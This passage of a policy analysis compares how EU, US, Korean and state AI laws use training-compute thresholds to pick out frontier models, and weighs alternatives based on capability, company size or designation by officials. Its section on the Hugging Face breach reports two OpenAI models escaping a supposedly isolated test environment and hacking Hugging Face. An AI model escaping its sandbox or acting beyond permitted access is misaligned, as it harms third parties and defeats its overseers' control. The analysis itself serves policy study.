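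A system that passes 10^26 FLOP therefore isn't automatically covered. The additional conditions exclude ordinary systems that would pass a fixed threshold as computation gets cheaper. But they also remove much of the advantage of using compute, because a company may not be able to tell whether a system meets them until it is finished.

A covered company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also have arrangements to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results of this work to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act applies to companies abroad if their activities affect the Korean market or Korean users.

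The sanctions are light. If a company neglects its safety duties, the ministry can order it to correct the failure, and can fine it only if it disobeys. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. When the Act took effect, the government also announced that it would not impose fines for at least a year. For a company able to pay for 10^26 FLOP of compute, the order and the publicity probably matter more than the fine.

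### The regimes compared

| Regime | Compute threshold | Other conditions | Main duties | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological sequence data | None | Report training plans, security, control of weights and red-team results | Ongoing; quarterly under the proposed rule | Commerce Department | $10,000, one year in prison or both |
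| EU AI Act | 10^25 (10^23 indicates a general-purpose model) | None, but the provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk | Notify; evaluate the model; reduce systemic risks; secure the model; report serious incidents | Notification within two weeks | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | All: transparency report and incident reports. Large developers: framework and risk summaries | Report by release; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | The public; Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
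| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | 10^26 | As in California | As in California, plus registration of large developers | Report by release; incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | The public; office within the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million per violation, large developers only |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | 10^26 | As in California | As in New York; framework and independent audit from 2028 | As in New York | The public; emergency management agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million per violation, large developers only |
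| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 | Most advanced technology; wide and serious effects | Manage risks; monitor incidents; submit results | Throughout the system's life | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won, after disobeying an order |

The thresholds differ in ways the table doesn't show. In the three states, compute alone determines coverage. A general-purpose model is a frontier model if and only if it exceeds 10^26 operations, regardless of how capable or dangerous it is. In South Korea, a system must exceed the threshold and also meet other conditions to be covered. In the EU, a model above the threshold is covered unless its provider proves that it is an exception, and the Commission can also extend coverage to models below the threshold.

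These differences affect how a badly chosen threshold can be corrected. If the European figure is too low, providers of harmless models can ask for an exemption, but each has to prepare a case. If it is too high, the Commission can designate the models it misses. The state laws have neither remedy, so a mistaken figure stays in force until the legislature amends the law. South Korea can exclude weak systems above its threshold but can't use the same provision to cover strong ones below it.

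The regimes also differ in when officials find out about a model. Biden's order covered plans to train models, and the EU's two-week notification period can begin before training does. In the three states, the first public sign of a new frontier model may be the transparency report published on the day of its release.

### One model under each regime

A hypothetical company with $200 million in annual revenue and no affiliates trains a general-purpose language model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and plans to offer it worldwide. To include every regime, this example assumes that Biden's order is still in force and that the New York and Illinois laws have already taken effect.

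Under Biden's order, the company does not have to report this model, which has used half the threshold of 10^26 operations. If the model had been trained mainly on biological sequences, it would have used 500 times the lower threshold for such models, and the company would have had to report its plans.

In the EU, the model's training compute is five times the threshold, so the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk. If the company books computing power on 1 March for a run starting on 1 April, and knows from the booking that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP, it must notify the Commission by 15 March, before training begins. If the two weeks started only when the model passed the threshold, notice could come too late to be of much use. The 100,000-chip cluster would pass 10^25 FLOP on the third day and finish the run after about two weeks, but the company would have until the seventeenth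 day to notify.

The company could argue that its model is well short of the most advanced ones. This might be plausible because its compute is below the American threshold, but the company would need evidence of what the model can do. If the Commission rejects the argument, the company has the same duties as a provider many times its size. Three percent of its annual turnover would be $6 million, so the maximum fine is the higher fixed amount of €15 million. Even at one dollar to the euro, that is 7.5% of its annual turnover.

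Of the six regimes, only the EU's covers this model. The company has no duties under the California, New York and Illinois laws, regardless of its revenue, because the model isn't a frontier model. The model is also below South Korea's threshold of 10^26, so the safety duties there don't apply, whatever its risks.

If the company trains the model further and brings its total to 1.2 × 10^26, Biden's order would require reports, including on the planned training. The company also becomes a frontier developer in all three states and must publish the basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents. With $200 million in revenue, however, it is exempt from publishing a framework, from registering in New York or Illinois, and from the main penalty clauses. South Korea's duties apply if the system also meets the decree's other conditions. The company's duties in the EU stay the same.

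If the model instead stays at 5 × 10^25 and the company's revenue is $2 billion, the three states still require nothing, but the maximum European fine rises to $60 million. The full state duties apply only if the company exceeds both the compute and revenue limits. With $2 billion in revenue and a model of 1.2 × 10^26, it would have to publish a framework, register in New York and Illinois, and send the states regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of the model. It could also have to pay up to $3 million for a repeated violation.

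## How well training compute identifies dangerous models

A compute threshold can miss a dangerous model or cover a harmless one. Its accuracy matters more in California, New York and Illinois than in the EU, because the EU can correct either error case by case.

Heim and Koessler make a detailed case for using training compute in spite of these errors. Their argument rests on five main premises:

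1. More training compute generally produces more capable models, and more capable models generally pose greater risks.
2. A developer can estimate the figure early.
3. Outsiders can check it.
4. A high threshold spares small developers.
5. Crossing the threshold should lead to closer scrutiny of a model and should not settle which safeguards it needs.

Heim and Koessler call training compute a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy" for the risk of large-scale harm. They claim only that it works better than any other measure officials could use as early.

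Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is so uncertain, and changes so fast, that current thresholds will probably fail to reduce risk. She would prefer thresholds that are adjusted as the field changes, combined with other measures of risk. Heim and Koessler reply that she misdescribes the existing rules and overlooks the thresholds' purpose as a first filter.

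When a compute threshold serves as a first filter, closer scrutiny can clear the harmless models it catches, but dangerous models below the threshold never get that scrutiny. A first filter can therefore have many false alarms but must have very few misses, so the argument over the threshold depends mostly on how many dangerous models fall below it.

### From compute to capability to harm

The evidence for the first premise comes from scaling laws, which relate a model's training compute to its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Researchers found these laws by training many models of different sizes. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that loss is roughly proportional to C^−0.05, where C is training compute, when a developer divides the compute well between model size and data. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a fall of about 11%. The pattern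 held across several orders of magnitude of compute.

Officials worry about cyberattacks and biological weapons, though, not text prediction. Hooker objects that scaling laws predict loss much better than particular abilities. Heim and Koessler claim only that lower loss tends to go with greater capability. Even if that is true on average, an 11% fall in loss could leave one ability unchanged and turn failure into success in another.

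Capability predicts harm even less reliably than compute predicts capability, because harm also depends on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler point out that capability can increase risk without misuse. People use a more capable model more widely and rely on it more heavily, so its failures do more damage.

Hooker supports her case with small models that outperform much larger ones. For example, Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters, did worse than Meta's Llama 3 8B, released the following year with 8 billion. Llama used about a fifth as much training compute, 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP compared with Falcon's 3.8 × 10^24. These totals are calculated from the token counts their developers published (about 15 trillion for Llama and 3.5 trillion for Falcon).

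Some comparisons of this sort prove less than they seem to, because a model's size is not the same as its training compute. Hooker also mentions BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model from 2022 that much smaller models have outperformed. BLOOM was trained on only about 366 billion tokens, which comes to 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Llama 3 8B has less than a twentieth of BLOOM's parameters but used nearly twice its compute. If Llama 3 8B is the better model, that fits the view that more training compute produces more capable models.

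A harder test is to take models that experts considered to be at the frontier and see how many of them exceed the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues list eight examples of frontier models as of March 2025. For four of them, the developers have published enough to apply the formula for training compute:

| Model | Parameters active per token | Training tokens | Approximate pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
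| DeepSeek's R1 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Alibaba's QwQ-32B | 32 billion | 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| Tencent's Hunyuan-Turbo S | 56 billion | 16 trillion | 5.4 × 10^24 |
| Meta's Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |

All four are below the European threshold of 10^25, and none comes close to 10^26. The figures leave out further training and any synthetic data, but to reach the European threshold, those would have to add more than half to the largest total and more than triple the smallest. Including QwQ-32B and Llama 3.3 is generous, since they weren't the best models available that month. R1 is a stronger example, because DeepSeek reported results comparable to those of OpenAI's o1, a leading model of a few months earlier.

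Llama 3.3 also shows how quickly a company can match the performance of a model above a compute threshold with one below it. Meta said that Llama 3.3 performed about as well as Llama 3.1 405B, which it had released less than five months earlier. Llama 3.3 used about a sixth as much compute, which puts it below the European threshold that Llama 3.1 405B exceeds.

Compute is an even worse indicator of danger for specialised models, such as the biological ones for which the Biden order set a separate, much lower threshold. Heim and Koessler limit their argument to general-purpose models and expect other rules to cover some specialised ones.

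### How fast the required compute falls

Every fixed threshold becomes less reliable as algorithms become more efficient. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that first took C₀ operations takes C₀ / g^t operations after t years.

Published estimates of g run from about 3 to 60, largely because they measure different things. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict standard texts and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a factor of 2.8 a year. Their uncertainty range of five to fourteen months corresponds to factors between 1.8 and 5.3.

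Aaron Scher arrived at the high figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (2025). He estimated how much less compute later developers need each year to match a benchmark score that someone else has already reached. Unlike the first developer, they know that the result is possible, can read about the methods, and can train on text generated by stronger models. This rate is arguably the relevant one for a compute threshold, since officials want to know how soon a dangerous ability will appear in models below it.

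The following table applies three rates to a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP:

| Yearly gain | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| Sixtyfold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

At the threefold rate, the compute needed for the capability is still just above the European threshold after two years, but at the sixfold rate it is well below. The sixtyfold rate implies a fall in cost that is difficult to believe. If an hour on an H100 chip costs $2 and the chip runs at 40% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. Two years later, a developer could get the same capability for about $39,000. Either a rate that high can't last or benchmark scores overstate how much of the original ability later developers have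 reproduced.

There is also evidence that small developers benefit less than the averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the measured improvement came from methods whose advantage grows with scale. Someone training a small model would gain less from those methods, so capabilities would reach models below a threshold more slowly than the table implies.

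Heim and Koessler accept that efficiency gains weaken the link between a given FLOP figure and a given level of risk, but they expect the change to be gradual enough for regulators to adjust. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Heim and Nicholas Brown argue that better methods let small developers reach old capabilities but also let the companies with the most compute reach new ones. The largest developers would therefore still tend to be the first to find a new dangerous capability, and a threshold that covers them would give officials some warning before it spread.

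This is probably the best defence of a fixed threshold against the efficiency objection, but it assumes that the leading companies will keep using very large training runs for their best models. If better methods let them get the same or better results from smaller runs, a new danger could appear first in a model below the threshold.

### Gains from reinforcement learning, distillation and inference

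Epoch AI estimated in *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute Than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5, OpenAI's new flagship model, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. According to Epoch, OpenAI got more for its money by expanding reinforcement learning on a smaller model than it would have by doing another huge pre-training run.

Epoch AI estimated, without figures from OpenAI, that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was still the stronger model on most tests, so a threshold set between the two totals would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed GPT-5. Epoch thought the dip would be temporary, because developers would run out of reinforcement learning gains that take little compute, and GPT-6 would probably need more compute again.

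Enough reinforcement learning can push a model's total compute back up. When xAI presented Grok 4 in July 2025, its chart showed about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Heim and Koessler left later training out of the count because fine-tuning added around 1%, but that reason no longer holds for every model. If a developer used 6 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and the same again for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.2 × 10^26 would exceed the American threshold. Heim and Koessler's method would count only the pre-training, which is far below the threshold. Counting all training compute fixes this problem but doesn't help with GPT-5, where the concern is that the whole total was smaller.

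Distillation can improve a model with very little compute, even when the count includes generating the training examples. DeepSeek used R1 to produce about 800,000 examples and fine-tuned several smaller models on them, including one with 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek reported that this model outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini on several benchmarks. Even if each example were 10,000 tokens long, generating them all would take about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, and training the 32-billion-parameter model on them twice would take 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The total is about a thousandth of the compute used to train that model before fine-tuning.

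Heim and Koessler also claim that a developer can't easily avoid a compute threshold, because using less compute makes the model worse if the architecture and training method stay the same. But a developer that already has a stronger model can change the training method by distilling that model into a smaller one. Somebody still has to train the stronger model first, and a threshold may cover it, but the warning then concerns that model and not the smaller ones that people go on to use.

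The training total excludes inference compute, which can have a large effect on what a model can do. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation tested a preview version of OpenAI's o3 on the ARC-AGI visual puzzles. The model scored 75.7% with a limited amount of compute and 87.5% with about 172 times as much. Its training compute was the same in both tests, so a threshold based on training compute doesn't distinguish them, although a user willing to pay for the extra inference would have a more capable tool.

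A criminal with a small budget and a government with a large one can get quite different abilities from the same model weights, and the training record doesn't show how large the difference will be, which matters for predicting misuse. Defenders of thresholds can reply that inference compute multiplies an ability that training had to create first. That is broadly right, but it means that officials who want to catch a given danger have to set the training threshold lower than tests using little inference compute would suggest.

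### Claude models below the American threshold

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. If he is right, most of a leading developer's models that year fell below the threshold that California, New York, Illinois and South Korea chose to identify frontier models.

McCandlish is in a position to know, but he gave no totals for individual models, so his statement doesn't show whether Mythos, whose hacking ability alarmed the White House, was above or below the threshold. He also didn't explain how he counted. A model's pre-training compute could be under 10^26 even if its total, including reinforcement learning and synthetic data, was over it. Nobody outside the company has checked the claim. "Most" could also describe a year of many small models and a few very large ones, in which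 case the threshold would be working roughly as intended.

The legal effect would vary by jurisdiction. If Anthropic has trained at least one model above 10^26, California's law applies to it, but the company's transparency reports and summaries of internal risk need to cover only models above that threshold. Anthropic may choose to publish the same information about its smaller models, and may stop at any time. The EU's presumption would still apply to any of the smaller models above 10^25, but McCandlish's figure doesn't show how many there are.

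California's legislators widened this gap while considering SB 53. According to an Assembly committee analysis, they narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, excluding models below the compute threshold and removing the attorney general's power to adjust the definitions. In the act's findings, as archived by AGORA, they acknowledged that models from smaller companies or "behind the frontier" may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need more legislation.

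The findings assume that later models of concern will come from smaller companies or lag behind the best. McCandlish's statement and the estimate for GPT-5 raise the possibility that a large company's newest and most capable models could also fall below the threshold. That would undermine the defence that the biggest training runs reveal new dangers first. The evidence is too weak to establish that this has happened at 10^26. Establishing it would require comparing the models' actual compute totals, all counted the same way, with their test results.

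### Early notice, outside checks and cost

The second premise, that developers can estimate compute early, holds up well for pre-training. Compute for reinforcement learning is harder to predict because a developer can continue training for as long as test results improve. A company might plan to use 8 × 10^25 FLOP, see good results and end up using 1.1 × 10^26. The capability that should concern officials might also emerge late, during a stage that was a small part of the original estimate.

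Hooker's evidence shows that training compute is often a poor indicator of whether a model is dangerous. Compute is still useful because, unlike the alternatives, it gives notice before training. A more accurate measure that is available only after training can't replace it.

Outside checks, the third premise, are too imprecise to show whether a model close to a threshold has crossed it. This problem will be more common if the leading developers' models cluster around 10^26, as McCandlish's statement suggests some may.

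More companies can afford to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP than the threshold of 10^26. If a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $140 million, a run of 10^25 costs about $14 million, which a start-up with a few good investors can raise. The European threshold therefore excludes universities and most small firms, but not every new company.

Both sums will also shrink. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, the cost of reaching 10^26 falls from $140 million to $35 million in five years. Heim and Koessler count this as a reason to raise thresholds over time, but better algorithmic efficiency is a reason to lower them. Because both trends continue at once, a regulator can't keep both covering dangerous models and sparing small companies by adjusting a single threshold.

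### Models covered needlessly

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed each threshold if training compute keeps growing. By the end of 2028, they expect 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26, with 90% confidence in each range. They also expect the number of new models above each threshold to rise every year.

Kumar and Manning considered a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that it would cover 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. An office with a few dozen technical staff could plausibly study that many models in some depth, but it could not do the same for several hundred, even if many of them were closely related.

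These forecasts are about coverage rather than danger. Covering a model is unnecessary only if the model is harmless, and whether it is harmless depends on what officials compare it with. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2028 would be as capable as one trained using 2023 methods with 243 (3^5) times as much compute, or 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP. That is far more than anyone used in 2023. The model would be unremarkable by the standards of 2028 but extraordinary by those of 2023, when the EU's negotiators settled on the 10^25 figure.

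The EU's legal test compares a model with the most advanced ones, so a large share of the models above 10^25 in 2028 should qualify for an exemption, and the Commission would face many requests. One objection is that a model with a fixed danger, such as giving useful help with a pathogen, doesn't become safer because better models exist. Heim and Koessler answer that it might if defences improve in the meantime, and they list society's ability to cope with attacks and failures among the reasons for changing a threshold. This is plausible for software vulnerabilities, because defenders can use the same models to find and repair them. It is harder to see defences improving as quickly in biology.

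The forecasts could also be too high. Kumar and Manning extrapolated from a period in which better models nearly always took more compute. If developers now get more of their gains from reinforcement learning and distillation, fewer models will exceed 10^26 than expected. The regulator would have fewer needless cases to review, but the threshold would also miss more dangerous models. A low count of covered models would therefore be weak evidence that the threshold is well placed.

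The burden of needless coverage depends on the duties attached. A one-page notification for 300 models would be little work. The EU's duties are much heavier, although developers can seek an exemption. This procedure resembles Heim and Koessler's suggestion that compute can automatically trigger precautionary safeguards if developers can later have them removed. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that thresholds are "often imperfect but necessary", and that policymakers need to be able to replace the metric as well as update the number.

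### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models, one already public and one unreleased, in what it believed was an isolated environment when they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. A later California Assembly analysis, drawing on a Politico report, describes 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. California had written SB 53 partly to address the risk of loss of control, and the law had been in force for six months.

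Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to the state, the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. "Reporting threshold" could equally refer to the 10^26 training compute figure or to the seriousness of the incident, so the state's statement does not establish that the compute figure failed.

The law's definition of an incident is enough to explain the result. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that a developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The breach was an intrusion into computers, so it could have fallen outside the law even if both models had been trained with 10^27 FLOP. The state evidently didn't think the separate rule on models that deceive their developers applied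 either.

The history of the law supports this reading. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which its author, Scott Wiener, now says he should have signed. SB 1047 also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, together with a training cost of more than $100 million. But it defined a safety incident more broadly, to include a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Wiener's bill might therefore have required a report on the breach, but because of this broader definition rather than a different compute figure.

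One or both models may also have been below 10^26. OpenAI doesn't normally publish training compute, so outsiders can't check. The breach is therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of compute thresholds, but it is relevant to two of the assumptions behind them.

One assumption behind compute reporting thresholds is that danger comes mainly from exceptional ability. According to the Assembly's analysis, most skilled hackers could have used the techniques in the attack. If much of the damage came from persistence and speed, models trained with less compute may be able to do the same before long. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP would need less than 10^25 within a year and a half. The other assumption is that release is the right time to provide information. One of the two models in the breach had not been released, so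 a transparency report on it would not yet have been due in California.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 without relying on a compute threshold. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit alleges a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law. These general rules apply regardless of how much compute was used to train a company's models, but they take effect only after something has gone wrong.

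Two days after Bonta filed the suit, the state published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report by its Government Operations Agency with advice from four outside experts. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) leads with four proposals, none of which is a new compute threshold: emergency shutdown powers, baseline standards for developers, continuing independent oversight, and authority to limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI.

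The report's proposals on incident reporting are its most direct response to the breach. They would shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Wiblin, who supports the plan, explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that developers would also have to report any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. That change would require them to report a breach like the one in July if the law covered the models involved.

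The compute threshold would still matter if the standards covered only large frontier companies, as Wiblin describes. In that case, if legislators keep the present definition of a frontier model, a developer that had never trained a model above 10^26 FLOP could lose control of a capable model and not have to report it. The governor's announcement, by contrast, describes standards that "all AI companies must follow", so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP would have to meet the same baseline as one trained with 2 × 10^26.

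## Thresholds based on capability, company size or official designation

Lawmakers who don't want to rely on training compute alone can base rules on tests of what a model can do, regulate every developer above a certain size, or let officials choose which models to cover. They can also combine any of these methods with a compute threshold. The methods differ in what officials need to know about a model or its developer, and how early they can know it.

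### Capability tests

A capability threshold applies to any model that reaches a set score on a test of some ability. Officials must choose the ability, write tasks to measure it, set the score and the test conditions (including how much inference compute the model may use), and get access to the model. A capability threshold gives later notice than a compute threshold, even if developers test unfinished versions.

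Scores also vary by chance. Suppose a test has 100 tasks of similar difficulty, and the law applies to any model that solves at least 60. A model that solves 55% of such tasks on average has about an 18% chance of reaching 60. With 400 tasks and a passing score of 240, the chance falls to about 2.5%, but this requires writing 300 more tasks.

The passing score can be absolute or relative. An absolute score stays the same, so more models reach it as models improve, while a relative score rises with the best models. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities is relative because it compares a model with the most advanced ones.

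The US executive order of June 2026 uses a capability test limited to cyber ability, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was bad at hacking would not qualify. According to the text published by the White House, agencies had 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process and determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA and, where appropriate, defence officials. The order doesn't set a score or specify whether the level is absolute or relative.

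A developer therefore can't tell from public information whether the government will designate its model, but it can ask while the model is still under development. hightechir argues in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that this pressures companies to join a supposedly voluntary scheme, since asking is the only way to find out. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advise developers in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* to start assessing their models' cyber abilities themselves and to consider getting staff security clearances. Both steps are easier for a large company than a small one.

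Outsiders can't check the designations. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. But she points out that researchers, journalists and smaller companies can't learn what the threshold is, how officials set it or whether they apply it consistently.

The government has also kept the rules around the test secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had finalised its framework in August without releasing it. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said there was still no public answer as to which models the framework covers. By then, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the big developers had read the rules in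 a preview from which the government had largely left out open-source developers.

Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the secrecy, arguing that nobody can yet certify a model as safe and that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. That is a fair reason to keep test results secret, but a weaker one for hiding which models the framework covers.

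In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) proposes a public screen for AI models, based on compute or capability, that would tell developers whether to expect a review while the tests themselves stayed secret. American export controls have long used public measures, such as encryption key length or processor speed, while the government's own assessment methods stayed classified. A compute-based screen would work much like the first filter that Heim and Koessler recommend, with the classified tests providing the closer scrutiny.

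### Company size

A company-level threshold applies to a developer based on a characteristic of the business, usually its revenue or spending. The duties of a company above the threshold can extend to all its AI work, including models that no compute threshold would cover.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that rules for frontier AI should focus on the large companies that develop it, with annual spending on AI research and development as one possible trigger. Much of the danger depends on how a company behaves across all its models, such as how it guards its weights and research secrets and what it lets unreleased models do. A spending threshold is also less sensitive to changes in training methods, because a company that moves money from pre-training to reinforcement learning may fall below a compute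 threshold even though its total spending hasn't changed.

Regulators need to define the company so that a developer can't stay below a size threshold by splitting itself into subsidiaries. They also need reliable accounts. Total revenue is fairly easy to check because auditors already examine it. AI revenue is harder to define. If a search engine adds AI-written answers to its results, someone has to decide how much of its advertising income comes from AI. Research spending raises similar problems, such as whether to include the cost of chips that a company uses partly for research and partly for serving customers.

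Revenue and spending thresholds also cover different companies. A young laboratory may spend $1.5 billion of its investors' money on research in a year while earning very little. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI start-ups, favours revenue thresholds as a way to spare what it calls "Little Tech". It has a financial interest in them, since they would spare even start-ups that raise billions. A revenue threshold can also lag behind a company's growth. California uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose 2027 revenue passes $500 million in March wouldn't be a large frontier developer until January 2028.

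Company size by itself is a poor measure of danger. A spending threshold would cover a retailer that spends $1 billion a year on product-recommendation software but not a small laboratory with a model that is very good at hacking. The state laws therefore apply their revenue test only to companies that have also passed the compute threshold.

### Designation by officials

A designation power lets officials decide case by case which models to cover. They need a way to notice a model, evidence about it, and legal criteria that a company can use to contest the decision.

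The EU AI Act lets the Commission designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP. The model must have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for the Commission to consider:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy use;
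- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its impact on the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
- the number of registered end users.

The Act doesn't say how much each criterion counts or set a passing score. The Commission can therefore respond to unforeseen kinds of models, but a developer that trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP can't be sure in advance whether the duties for systemic risk will apply. User counts also work badly for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights and run a copy without registering with the developer.

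A scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel must give reasons for the alert, but the Commission decides whether to act on it. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months if the provider has new and detailed reasons.

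The US government has restricted particular models without any published criteria, so their developers could not have predicted the restrictions from a public threshold. On 12 June 2026, ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Anthropic's models were unavailable for nineteen days, by De Mooy's account. Later that month, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group critical of the administration, regards this as de facto licensing, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

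### Changing a threshold

In the EU, the Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a type of regulation the AI Act authorises it to make. It must first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then have three months to object and can extend this by another three. Even this fairly quick procedure would lag behind if algorithmic efficiency improved sixfold a year, because the compute needed for a given capability would fall by more than half in six months.

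California's procedure is slower because the Department of Technology can only recommend a new figure, which the legislature must then adopt. If the department recommended a lower threshold on 1 January 2027 and the legislature passed a bill that year, the new figure would normally apply from 1 January 2028. At the sixfold rate, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP at the time of the recommendation would take 1.7 × 10^25 by then. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report on implementing SB 53, counts the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

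The American capability threshold is probably the easiest to change. The order requires consultation within the government, but no public notice, vote or waiting period. The NSA's director could lower the threshold in a week, and developers outside the process would have no way of knowing.

### Anthropic's combined test

Anthropic (2026) proposed a combined test in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June. A developer would have to meet this condition:

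C > 10^25 FLOP and (R > $500 million or S > $1 billion)

C is the training compute of a model the company develops, R is the company's annual revenue from AI, and S is its annual spending on AI research and development. Anthropic would adjust the revenue figure for inflation and have a government agency review the criteria at least once a year. It also suggests a capability threshold may make sense later, because dangerous models may come to need less compute.

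The financial tests exempt small companies, so the compute threshold can be ten times lower than in the state laws. If McCandlish is right about Anthropic's 2026 models, the company's own threshold would probably cover many that the state laws miss.

Requiring a model to meet two tests instead of one spares more harmless models but misses more dangerous ones. Suppose each of two independent tests catches 90% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones. Requiring both would catch 81% of the dangerous models and 4% of the harmless ones, while requiring either would catch 99% and 36%. Compute and spending tend to rise together, so requiring both would miss fewer dangerous models than this calculation suggests. Most of those missed would belong to small or very efficient developers.

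In the autumn, Anthropic turned the framework into a draft bill and showed it to members of Congress. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, criticised its scope on 17 October. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups.

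The financial tests would exclude start-ups if the bill keeps both of them. A company with $100 million in AI revenue and $300 million in research spending, for example, would be exempt however much compute it used. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports an Anthropic spokesperson's statement that the bill represents the framework's proposals. But Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary of the private draft, attributes the financial tests to the framework and doesn't confirm that they are in the bill.

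*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes the reply to critics of the draft by Anthropic's federal affairs chief, Anthony Cimino. He listed four main criticisms, which did not include the compute threshold. Two months before Sacks's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had defended the company's approach more generally. According to Fortune (2026), he said that the company tries to write proposals that slow down frontier developers and favour smaller competitors, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain size.

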